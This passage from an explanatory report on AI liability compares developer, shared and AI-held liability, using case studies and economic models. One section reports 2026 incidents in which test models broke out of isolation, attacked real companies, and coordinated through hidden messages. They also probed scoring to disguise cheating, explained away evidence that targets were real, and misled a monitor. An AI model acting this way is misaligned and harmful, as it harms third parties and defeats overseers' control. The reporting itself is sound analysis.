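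The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers an autonomous weapon that chooses its own target and commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, the officer who sent it out didn't pick the target, and punishing a machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because someone must be accountable for deaths in war.

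Brensing (2026) comes closer to the worry about false confidence. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* argues that making developers, operators or owners responsible works as long as humans have real control, even indirectly. Brensing thinks this responsibility becomes increasingly "formal" once AI systems pursue goals on their own, and proposes giving AI a limited legal status in response. Responsibility that is merely formal could reassure the public without making anyone safer.

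These arguments are more convincing about blame than about liability. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, points out that law is a social construct, so legal responsibility doesn't have to match a theory of who is really an agent. The article is about holding AI itself responsible, but the same reasoning applies to companies. A legislature can make a developer pay for harm without claiming that the developer controlled what happened.

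Even the argument about blame may go too far. A developer can't predict everything its model will do, but it decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. Similarly, someone who lets a tiger loose in a town would clearly be to blame if it bit someone, even though they couldn't have predicted whom.

### When the wrong person gets the blame

People often blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had helped leave them unprepared.

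EPIC, a professional network for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the "moral crumple zone" in Elish's title protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Blaming the wrong party can therefore create false confidence. For example, blaming a pilot when the plane was at fault makes the plane look safer than it is. Full developer liability would move the cost of harm to the company that made the technology, which should make this mistake less common.

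A developer could still direct attention to someone else. When a Meta model broke into another company's systems in 2026, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the firm running the test, as Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular had some control over the test environment, so it isn't much like Elish's pilots. But its mistake explains only how the model got online. People also need to know why the model then attacked a real company.

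### Strict liability as a warning

The older uses of strict liability suggest that the things it covers are hard to control. The law applies it to tigers because they remain dangerous even when their keepers are careful, and few people take this to mean that tigers are under control. Under the American Law Institute's test, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if a highly significant risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. A court that put the release of an AI model in this category would be saying that reasonable care can't make it safe.

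Strict liability hasn't replaced other checks on these activities either. American blasting companies need a federal licence or permit to obtain explosives. Nuclear plants have special liability rules, but they also have government inspectors permanently on site.

But what a liability rule implies about whether AI can be controlled depends on the rule. Product liability requires a defect, which implies that a normal product is reasonably safe, so the new European rules treat an AI agent more like a household appliance than a dangerous animal. A rule that makes the developer pay for any harm, from an invented citation to a cyberattack, could be read as either a warning that AI is dangerous or a guarantee that it is safe. Lawmakers worried about false confidence would do better to say openly that they are imposing strict liability because nobody fully controls the technology.

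Pearson's *Whodunit?* rejects the comparison with wild animals but also bases its argument on AI's unpredictability. Because AI is so complex and hard to understand, Pearson would protect users from negligence claims unless they acted recklessly or on purpose. Pearson expects companies to start looking for careless uses and filtering them out. The proposal doesn't assume that developers are in control of AI, but it could make users less careful, since they would no longer have to pay for ordinary carelessness.

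### Why a human should always answer for a machine

Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, argues that the law works mainly by discouraging people from doing wrong. Prison and fines discourage people because humans have a deep aversion to isolation and losing power, which machines lack. You could attach a bomb to a phone and set it to explode whenever the phone had been alone for five minutes, but that wouldn't give the phone's address book an aversion to being alone. If a company could transfer responsibility to its AI, the penalty would discourage nobody, and the company would have a new way to escape its obligations, much as some already do with shell companies.

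Schneier makes a similar argument about businesses. A company must honour a contract its human agent signs, and a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. If companies could avoid liability by blaming an AI, they would have a reason to replace people with AI even when the AI did the job worse.

Neither argument depends on AI being reliable. Schneier cites tests in which Google's AI summaries were wrong about 10% of the time. At more than five trillion searches a year, that would be roughly 16,000 wrong summaries a second. Schneier accepts that liability could devastate the feature, but thinks it would be good if liability forced Google to make such errors extremely rare.

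Bryson's position is more demanding, because whoever answers for a machine must also control its behaviour. Taken literally, this would rule out many of the most capable models. But Bryson also describes the responsible person as whoever chooses to let the system operate autonomously, and people do control that choice. In the hospital example, that choice might belong to the deployer or the hospital as much as to the developer.

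Bryson would also require companies to document how they build and train a system and to log its inputs and decisions, so that investigators could trace a failure back to the people responsible. The proposal would be more likely to create false confidence if lawmakers assigned responsibility without requiring these records.

### How much control did developers have in 2026?

Four leading developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Developers run these tests to find out how good a model is at hacking. They often switch off its usual safeguards and put it in an environment that shouldn't have internet access.

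| Developer | What its models did | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, other outside services and OpenAI's own systems in July | 20 July, about a week after the main attack |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents, the earliest in January | July and August, up to seven months later |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems in May | Late July, about two months later |
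| Meta | Broke into another company's system | Late July, according to the testing firm |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into part of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages.

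Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents that used this message board, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers to the test, and were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI found that its scoring system didn't run the check they were trying to get past, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

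OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the company repaired the affected system after an outage and restarted the tests. The leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

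Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

#### Anthropic

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models act as their developer intends). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew that the models could in fact reach the internet.

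Anthropic changed its mind in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It now thought the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers replayed parts of that run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

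Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

#### Google and Meta

Google's Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The model stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had decided they did not require public disclosure. Meta told Fortune (2026) in August that its model had behaved much like the other companies' models, and promised a full account after its investigation.

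#### Four failures or one?

Irregular has said that the same issue lay behind incidents at all four developers. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents were therefore largely a problem with one supplier, although they had looked like four companies losing control of four models.

This is a fair explanation of how most of the models got online, but not of why some kept attacking after seeing evidence that their targets were real. It also doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models found their own way onto the internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

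The developers knew that their models could hack, since they were testing that ability. They didn't foresee that the models would attack real targets during the tests, and they were slow to notice when it happened. But they could still do a lot once they knew. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack and delayed some of its training. Anthropic found that two newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs in a simulated test, which is still a high rate but much lower than Mythos 5's 82%.

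Anthropic also traced part of the problem to its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 it had trained. One version's training included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. This is hard to describe as a responsibility gap, because people at Anthropic chose which version to use, even though nobody there could have predicted the malicious package.

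The incidents also show that a company can accept responsibility while overestimating its control. In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and was cautiously optimistic that tighter controls and more alignment work could overcome this type of risk. In September, it said that robustly aligning extremely powerful future models was an unsolved problem. Accepting responsibility doesn't seem to have caused the earlier misjudgement, though. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

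### Do people ask for fewer checks?

After the incidents, many politicians asked for more checks on developers. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Several members of Congress proposed new liability rules or mandatory testing.

In late September, AI executives signed a document at the White House stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to Roll Call, it also listed controls and audits that companies should implement. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Senator Andy Kim warned against relying on voluntary promises that might be "empty declarations". The document left the companies in charge of arranging audits, though it didn't use company responsibility as a reason to drop them.

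Some officials, such as Bessent and Sacks, prefer existing liability law to new rules. This could lead to fewer checks, but their argument is mainly about incentives, and it could appeal to people who don't overestimate how well developers control AI.

Independent reviews can also create false confidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't redact anything. METR had much more access for a later review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other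 developers.

METR disclosed these limits, but a hospital manager who hears only that outsiders have reviewed a model may not know about them. Liability could help, because a court can order a developer to hand over evidence that a voluntary reviewer can't publish or never sees.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest precedent for a regulator relying too much on the company it was supposed to check. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

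The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets selected Boeing employees do much of this work on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

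After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive said the pilots hadn't completely followed the company's procedures. His statement drew attention away from the software, much like one of Elish's crumple zones.

Boeing could expect lawsuits if its planes crashed, and the two crashes cost it more than $20 billion. In 2021, it accepted responsibility for the second crash in an agreement with victims' families. The case is good evidence that a company can fail to take enough care even when it has a lot to lose, and that outside checks still matter.

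The FAA's trust in Boeing is weak evidence that liability creates false confidence. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, largely because it lacked the staff and expertise to do all the certification work itself. Boeing's long record of building planes probably did more to earn regulators' trust than liability law did.

Engineers wrote the rules that Boeing's software followed, so once they understood the flaw, they could change the software to compare two sensors. Anthropic, by contrast, couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. American law also doesn't require AI developers to get anything like an aircraft certificate before releasing a model, so there is no such check for liability to weaken.

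The shortage of expertise applies better to AI. A government that depends on developers' employees to understand their models may be tempted to let those employees check the models too, whether or not the developer has to pay for harm.

### Do guarantees make people too trusting?

No published study appears to test whether making an AI developer liable changes how controllable people think its AI is. Research on warranties and labels offers some indirect evidence.

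In *A Consumer-Side Experimental Examination of Signaling Theory* (1993), Boulding and Kirmani asked people to judge computers sold with different warranties. People took a better warranty as a sign of a better computer if the company seemed likely to honour it. This is often sensible, because a company that sells unreliable computers would lose money on a generous warranty.

Full liability gives a developer a reason to take care, but a hospital could mistake it for proof that the developer's agent is safe. A warranty that a company chooses to offer can reveal what it knows about its product, but a law that applies to every developer doesn't show which ones have safe models. Even a voluntary promise to pay reveals little if the developer doesn't know how its model will behave.

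People sometimes mistake legal documents for protection. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. Safety labels can also mislead. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites with one well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it.

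The AI study closest to this question is *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Scharowski and colleagues. In a survey of 302 people, a certification label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But the survey didn't test whether people trusted the AI more than it deserved, and an auditor's label is a more direct claim about safety than a rule about who pays for harm.

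The moral hazard experiment suggested earlier could also test for false confidence if researchers asked hospital managers how often they expect the agent to fail and how many checks they would want. Researchers could also vary the reason they give managers for making the developer pay for harm. Managers might relax if told that the developer pays because it knows its product best, but might ask for more checks if told that it pays because nobody can make the product completely safe.

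## Would it work better to share liability among developers, deployers, users or the AI itself?

Sharing liability would probably prevent more harm than full developer liability when business customers can also take useful precautions. The case for sharing is weaker when customers can't tell how safe an AI system is or have little chance of catching its mistakes. Holding the AI itself liable would probably make things worse, because it would give developers a way to avoid paying.

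### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. This party, the "cheapest cost avoider", needn't be the one who caused it or deserves the most blame.

Suppose the software firm in the hospital example has 200 hospital customers, and any one of three precautions would prevent the outages. Each hospital could keep its own backup for $5,000 a year, or $1 million in total. The software firm, as the deployer, could build automatic backups into its tool for $300,000. The developer could stop its model from changing live records without approval, but this would cost $2 million by slowing down thousands of other businesses that want their agents to work overnight. The deployer is the cheapest avoider, even though the developer's model made the mistake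 and the hospitals gave it access.

If only ten hospitals used the tool, their backups would cost $50,000 in total and they would be the cheapest avoiders. The cheapest avoider can therefore change as a product gains customers, and a court would struggle to keep track.

Calabresi suggested that when lawmakers can't tell who could prevent a harm most cheaply, they should put the cost on whoever can most easily pay someone else to take care. A developer or deployer already has contracts with its customers, so it could offer a discount to hospitals that keep backups. A patient could hardly pay a hospital to do so. This is a decent argument for making these companies pay first, even if a hospital could prevent the harm more cheaply.

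The principle works best when one precaution makes the others unnecessary. In the earlier two-party example, the total cost was lowest when both the developer and the hospital took care, so each needed to face some loss if harm occurred.

### Splitting the bill

In the $10 million outage, the developer was responsible for 50% of the harm, the deployer for 20% and the hospital for 30%. If all three can pay, each bears its own share whether liability is proportional or joint, because a company that pays the patients in full can usually recover the others' shares from them. But if the deployer is a bankrupt start-up, the patients lose $2 million under proportional liability. Under joint liability, the developer and the hospital have to cover that $2 million. This gives a developer a reason to find out whether its customers are competent and solvent, but it could also make the developer refuse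 to supply start-ups, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. The research on childbirth also suggests that people take more care when what they pay depends mainly on their own mistakes, as it does under proportional liability.

Companies can also divide the cost themselves through an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's liability. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over its AI's output. A deployer can also indemnify a developer.

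Because of such contracts, the legal rule may matter less than it seems. Suppose outages cost a hospital an expected $1,000 a year, and a $300 backup would cut this to $200. If the hospital bears the loss, it buys the backup. If the developer bears it, the developer can offer the hospital a $400 discount for keeping a backup. Both come out ahead, so the hospital keeps a backup under either rule. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that people take the same precautions no matter who is legally liable, if bargaining is easy and everyone is well informed.

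AI often fails to meet those conditions. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that experiments haven't supported the theorem very well, and that it is hard to bargain over the risks of a system nobody can predict. A small clinic that accepts standard terms isn't bargaining. Patients aren't part of the contract, and an indemnity from a bankrupt company is worthless. The legal rule probably matters least between a developer and a large hospital chain with good lawyers, and most for small customers and bystanders.

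### Making informed users pay more

Herbosch proposes sharing liability according to what the user knew. The proposal starts from the cases of a doctor who uses an AI agent to read scans, a driver whose partly self-driving car hits a cyclist, and a client who uses an AI tool instead of a lawyer. Herbosch assumes that everyone responds to costs and treats all the companies that built the agent as a single developer.

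When the client chose the tool and suffers the loss if it fails, Herbosch favours strict liability for the developer, reduced if the client was careless. Herbosch argues that the law wouldn't need to make the developer liable if the client knew exactly how good the tool was, because the client would rely on it only when that made sense, and better tools would sell better. But the client can't know this, because a developer can't fully describe a system whose behaviour it can't predict.

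The patient and the cyclist didn't choose the AI and may not know about it. Herbosch would let them claim from both the developer and the user. The developer would be strictly liable, while the doctor or driver would have to meet a standard of care that rises with their knowledge of the system. If the developer had warned that the agent often misses small tumours, the doctor would be expected to look for them.

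Sharing liability with users gives the developer an extra reason to explain its system's weaknesses, because an informed user bears more of the cost. Under full developer liability, a warning saves the developer money only if it prevents harm.

Developers might overwhelm users with warnings. A 300-page list of everything an agent might get wrong could make a hospital look well informed without helping its staff. Courts would have to decide whether the information was useful, especially since general warnings seem to have little effect on how people treat AI advice.

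Herbosch also rejects the idea that an AI system is good enough once it outperforms people. A doctor could be careless for using an outdated agent if a better one was reasonably available, even if the outdated agent outperforms most doctors.

The article is about AI that performs specific tasks, and the agents of 2026 do far more. A developer can tell a doctor how often an AI misses tumours on scans, but can't list everything a general-purpose agent might do with a hospital's computers. By Herbosch's reasoning, the less a developer can tell its users, the more of the cost it should bear.

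### When is it worth making users check?

De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability can be worthwhile only if it leads to monitoring. In their model, a user, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that could seriously harm the patient. An AI tool advises on the choice, but when it hallucinates, its advice is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the tool more reliable, but the doctor can't see how much it has spent.

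If the doctor is liable, they check the advice whenever checking is worth the effort. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for improvements customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it improves the tool, but the doctor may follow bad advice without checking it.

The economists illustrate this with a case where a cheap check catches 80% of hallucinations and the doctor worries only slightly about their reputation. The table below is calculated from the economists' figures. "Reliability" is the chance that the tool isn't hallucinating, and the benefit is everyone's total gain minus the harm and the cost of precautions.

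| Reliability at the start | If the user is liable | If the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | User checks, reliability stays at 50%, benefit 1.12 | No check, reliability rises to 63%, benefit 0.99 |
| 80% | User checks, reliability stays at 80%, benefit 2.04 | No check, reliability rises to 89%, benefit 2.19 |
| 90% | No check, reliability stays at 90%, benefit 2.36 | No check, reliability rises to 98%, benefit 2.60 |

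User liability is better until the AI's starting reliability reaches about 65%. Above that, developer liability is better because the developer's improvements are worth more than the user's checks. The economists made up the inputs, so the exact figure means little, but the best rule can change as the technology improves.

In the model, if users get better at catching mistakes, a liable developer may spend less on reliability because it expects them to catch more. Developer liability doesn't always make users reckless in the model either. A doctor who worries a lot about their reputation may avoid an unreliable tool altogether, knowing they would be tempted not to check it.

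De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays only if the user checked. This resembles strict liability with a contributory-fault defence, and it leaves few cases where simply making the user liable is better. But users may do pointless checks just to pass the cost to the developer, and they need to prove they checked. If the tool gets so reliable that nobody bothers to check it, the developer never pays and stops improving it.

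A simpler compromise is to split the damages between the developer and the user. If the user pays a larger share, the user checks more carefully but the developer invests less, so the best split depends on whether the checking or the investment matters more.

The model assumes that there is one developer, that both sides can pay damages in full, and that they don't reassign liability by contract. It fits a doctor reading one recommendation better than a hospital whose AI agent makes ten thousand changes overnight. The model's case for making the user liable is also weaker when checks are expensive.

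### Can liability shrink the safety budget?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that supplies a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer service chatbot. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes causes trouble, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer and the deployers can all pay for more safety training, although each batch of training data helps less than the one before.

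At first, only the deployers pay for accidents. The developer still invests in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, since the deployers keep part of the benefit when they negotiate the fee.

Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. This makes preventing an accident more valuable, which raises safety spending. It also makes the chatbot less profitable, so the companies sell less of it and have less reason to invest in it. In simplified form, the incentive to spend on safety is proportional to

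(M − u)(b + v)

Here M is the profit margin the chatbot would have if safety training were perfect, and b is the existing cost of accidents that training can prevent. The new liability adds a cost of v for those accidents and u for accidents that training can't prevent.

Suppose M is 100 and b is 10, so the incentive starts at 1,000. If the new rule adds 5 for preventable accidents and 10 for unpreventable ones, the incentive rises to 90 × 15 = 1,350. If it adds only 1 for preventable accidents and 20 for unpreventable ones, the incentive falls to 80 × 11 = 880. In the second case, the developer has more to pay but less reason to spend on safety. Total harm might still fall, because the companies would sell less.

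Full developer liability has this problem because it makes developers pay for things that safety training can do little about, such as a hospital's missing backup. If the hospital had to pay for its own carelessness, u would be smaller.

Tsoy also finds that merely moving some of the deployers' existing liability to the developer changes only the fee. The developer charges more to cover its new costs, and everyone invests and earns the same as before.

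This seems to contradict De Chiara and colleagues, who find that it matters a lot who pays. The main difference is that Tsoy's deployers know how much the developer has invested before they agree a fee, so the developer can charge for safety, while customers in the other model don't know. De Chiara and colleagues show that if accuracy were public, making the user liable would lead to the right amount of investment and checking. They think hidden accuracy is more realistic, because developers keep details of their training data and model design secret. That seems right for most customers, who can read benchmark scores but can't easily tell how an agent will behave in their own systems.

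Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes all deployers are alike. It also assumes that AI saves each of them only a modest amount, so it may not fit industries that AI is transforming.

### Cars that share the driving

Cars are a useful comparison because drivers and software already take turns at the same task. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding. That person must still make sure the car is insured and take over when the car signals them to. They lose their immunity if they don't do so within a set time. The government aims to bring the act fully into force in the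 second half of 2027.

The act mainly covers regulation and criminal law. If an authorised car breaks traffic laws, the government can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. An earlier act, from 2018, covers compensation. It makes the car's insurer pay the injured person, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to work out whether the software or the driver made the mistake. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An owner who knowingly skips a safety-critical software update can lose cover for their own injuries.

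This is close to Calabresi's principle, because responsibility for the driving moves to whoever controls the car at the time. Liability for the hospital's agent could be split similarly, with the hospital answering for changes its staff approve one by one and the developer or deployer answering for changes the agent makes alone. But an AI agent has no equivalent of the car's defined self-driving mode, which the government has tested and authorised, and staff who approve hundreds of changes an hour aren't really in control of them.

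Liability is harder to divide for Tesla's Autopilot, because it assists a driver who is supposed to keep watching the road. Britain's act doesn't protect drivers who use this kind of system. In the United States, juries decide how to divide the fault.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator.

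In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a crash involving a Model S using automated driving. This made Tesla liable for about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

Under full developer liability, Tesla would have had to pay all of the compensation, about $130 million. But the punitive damages cost Tesla far more than its share of the compensation, so the jury's percentages are a poor measure of how strongly the verdict deters Tesla.

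Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems had stalled in March.

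Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, reports that the family of a 76-year-old woman also sued both Tesla and the driver after a Model 3 crashed into her home. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. This should help Tesla but doesn't settle the case, since the Miami jury blamed Tesla in part even though McGee had also overridden the system.

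It makes sense to leave some of the liability with the manufacturer in such cases. Drivers already have strong reasons not to crash, so making them pay a larger share of the damages wouldn't stop them from relying too much on the system. The manufacturer can check whether the driver is watching the road and can prevent the system from running where it isn't safe.

### Could the AI pay?

In February 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, reports that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning the idea and that later EU proposals dropped it.

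An AI could itself be held liable if the law made it a legal person, as it already does with companies, which can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. The law professor Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could give AI this status if lawmakers wanted to. Supporters say this would give victims someone to sue when nobody can trace an AI's behaviour to a mistake by a particular person or company.

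An AI would also need money to pay damages. Some scholars point to the *peculium* of ancient Rome, a pool of assets with which a slave could do business despite having no legal personality. One compares it to an early limited liability company. The developer, deployer or user of an AI agent could pay into a similar fund before the agent started work.

Chesterman objects that giving an AI legal personality could let the people behind it escape liability. The manufacturer of a self-driving car could say that the car should pay the damages, but the victim would receive nothing if the car owned nothing. Chesterman concludes that no legal system should take this step at present. Herbosch adds that lawmakers would have to decide what an AI could legally do, where its money would come from and which humans would represent it.

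A fund would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the hospital's agent had $1 million and caused the $10 million outage. If the patients could sue only the agent, they would be left with $9 million in uncompensated losses, and whoever had paid into the fund would have no financial reason to prevent harm above $1 million. This is the judgment-proof problem again, but here the developer could create the defendant that can't pay in full. Full developer liability would give developers an especially strong reason to do so, unless the law kept them liable too.

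The fund could still be useful if it were added to the developer's liability. Patients could get the first $1 million quickly and claim the rest from the companies. But the agent doesn't need to be a legal person for this, since a law could require companies to set money aside. Chesterman prefers measures like this, along with records that let investigators trace what an AI did and strict duties to supervise it.

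Losing the money also wouldn't deter the AI itself, as Bryson's argument about penalties implies. A developer could train an agent to protect its balance, but would need a reason to. Victims would need the fund most if an agent had escaped everyone's control and nobody knew who had launched it, but such an agent is unlikely to have registered a fund.

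## What can safety regulation, insurance and compensation funds add?

Safety regulation can make developers guard against harms that they could never pay for or that nobody could trace to them. Insurance can do some of this if insurers inspect developers and charge riskier ones more, but many American insurers excluded AI from their policies in 2026. Compensation funds pay victims, but they make developers more careful only if riskier developers contribute more.

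### When rules work better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when a company understands its own risks better than the government does, because the company can choose its own precautions. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed the company's assets or victims can't prove who hurt them, since a duty to test a product applies whether or not anyone sues. Liability is often cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator has to check every company.

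Developers of the most advanced AI may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or may never be sued for it, and both problems favour regulation. Even a trillion-dollar developer couldn't pay for the worst disasters, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which downloaded model the criminal used. The cost of running a regulator also matters less than usual, because there would be only a few companies to check.

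Developers know far more about their models than any government does, but it's less clear whether this is a reason for or against regulation. A regulator that wrote detailed rules might require useless tests and miss a danger the engineers already knew about. But Ramakrishnan argues that the same fact supports regulation, because liability can discourage the people who know most from looking for dangers.

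These arguments are about different kinds of rule. A regulator needs a lot of knowledge to decide which safeguards every model should have. It needs much less to require developers to hand over test results and report accidents, and this information would help it learn.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Suppose a developer sells two AI agents, an ordinary one and one that runs intensive-care software. An outage does $100,000 of harm if it hits the first and $500,000 if it hits the second. As in the earlier example, the chance of an outage is 20% without testing, 10% with basic testing that costs $6,000, and 6% with exhaustive testing that costs $14,000. The regulator can't tell the agents apart, so it must set one standard for both. The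 developer can tell them apart, but under strict liability it pays for only half the harm because many victims never sue.

| Rule | Ordinary agent | Intensive-care agent | Total cost of testing and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic testing required, no liability | Basic | Basic | $72,000 |
| Exhaustive testing required, no liability | Exhaustive | Exhaustive | $64,000 |
| Liability alone | None | Exhaustive | $64,000 |
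| Basic testing required, plus liability | Basic | Exhaustive | $60,000 |

Under liability alone, the developer doesn't test the ordinary agent, because a $6,000 test would save it only $5,000 in damages. Requiring exhaustive testing wastes money on that agent. If the developer faces both regulation and liability, the regulator can require basic testing and rely on liability to make the developer test the dangerous product more thoroughly. In Shavell's model, too, the best regulatory standard is lower when companies also face liability.

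### What regulators of medicines and cars do

Regulators can stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it. In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in a poisonous liquid and sold the mixture without checking whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died. The law didn't require safety tests, so the government could prosecute the company only for a misleading label. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

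That power mattered in the early 1960s, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence about thalidomide. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but it never went on general sale in the United States, which had fewer than 20 known cases. Liability could have done little for the affected families beyond compensating them afterwards.

Approval also delays good products. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new rules had more than halved the number of new drugs each year. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because companies became more cautious after thalidomide, but the rules probably caused some of it. An approval system for AI models could cause similar delays, and even a few months would matter because AI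 is developing quickly.

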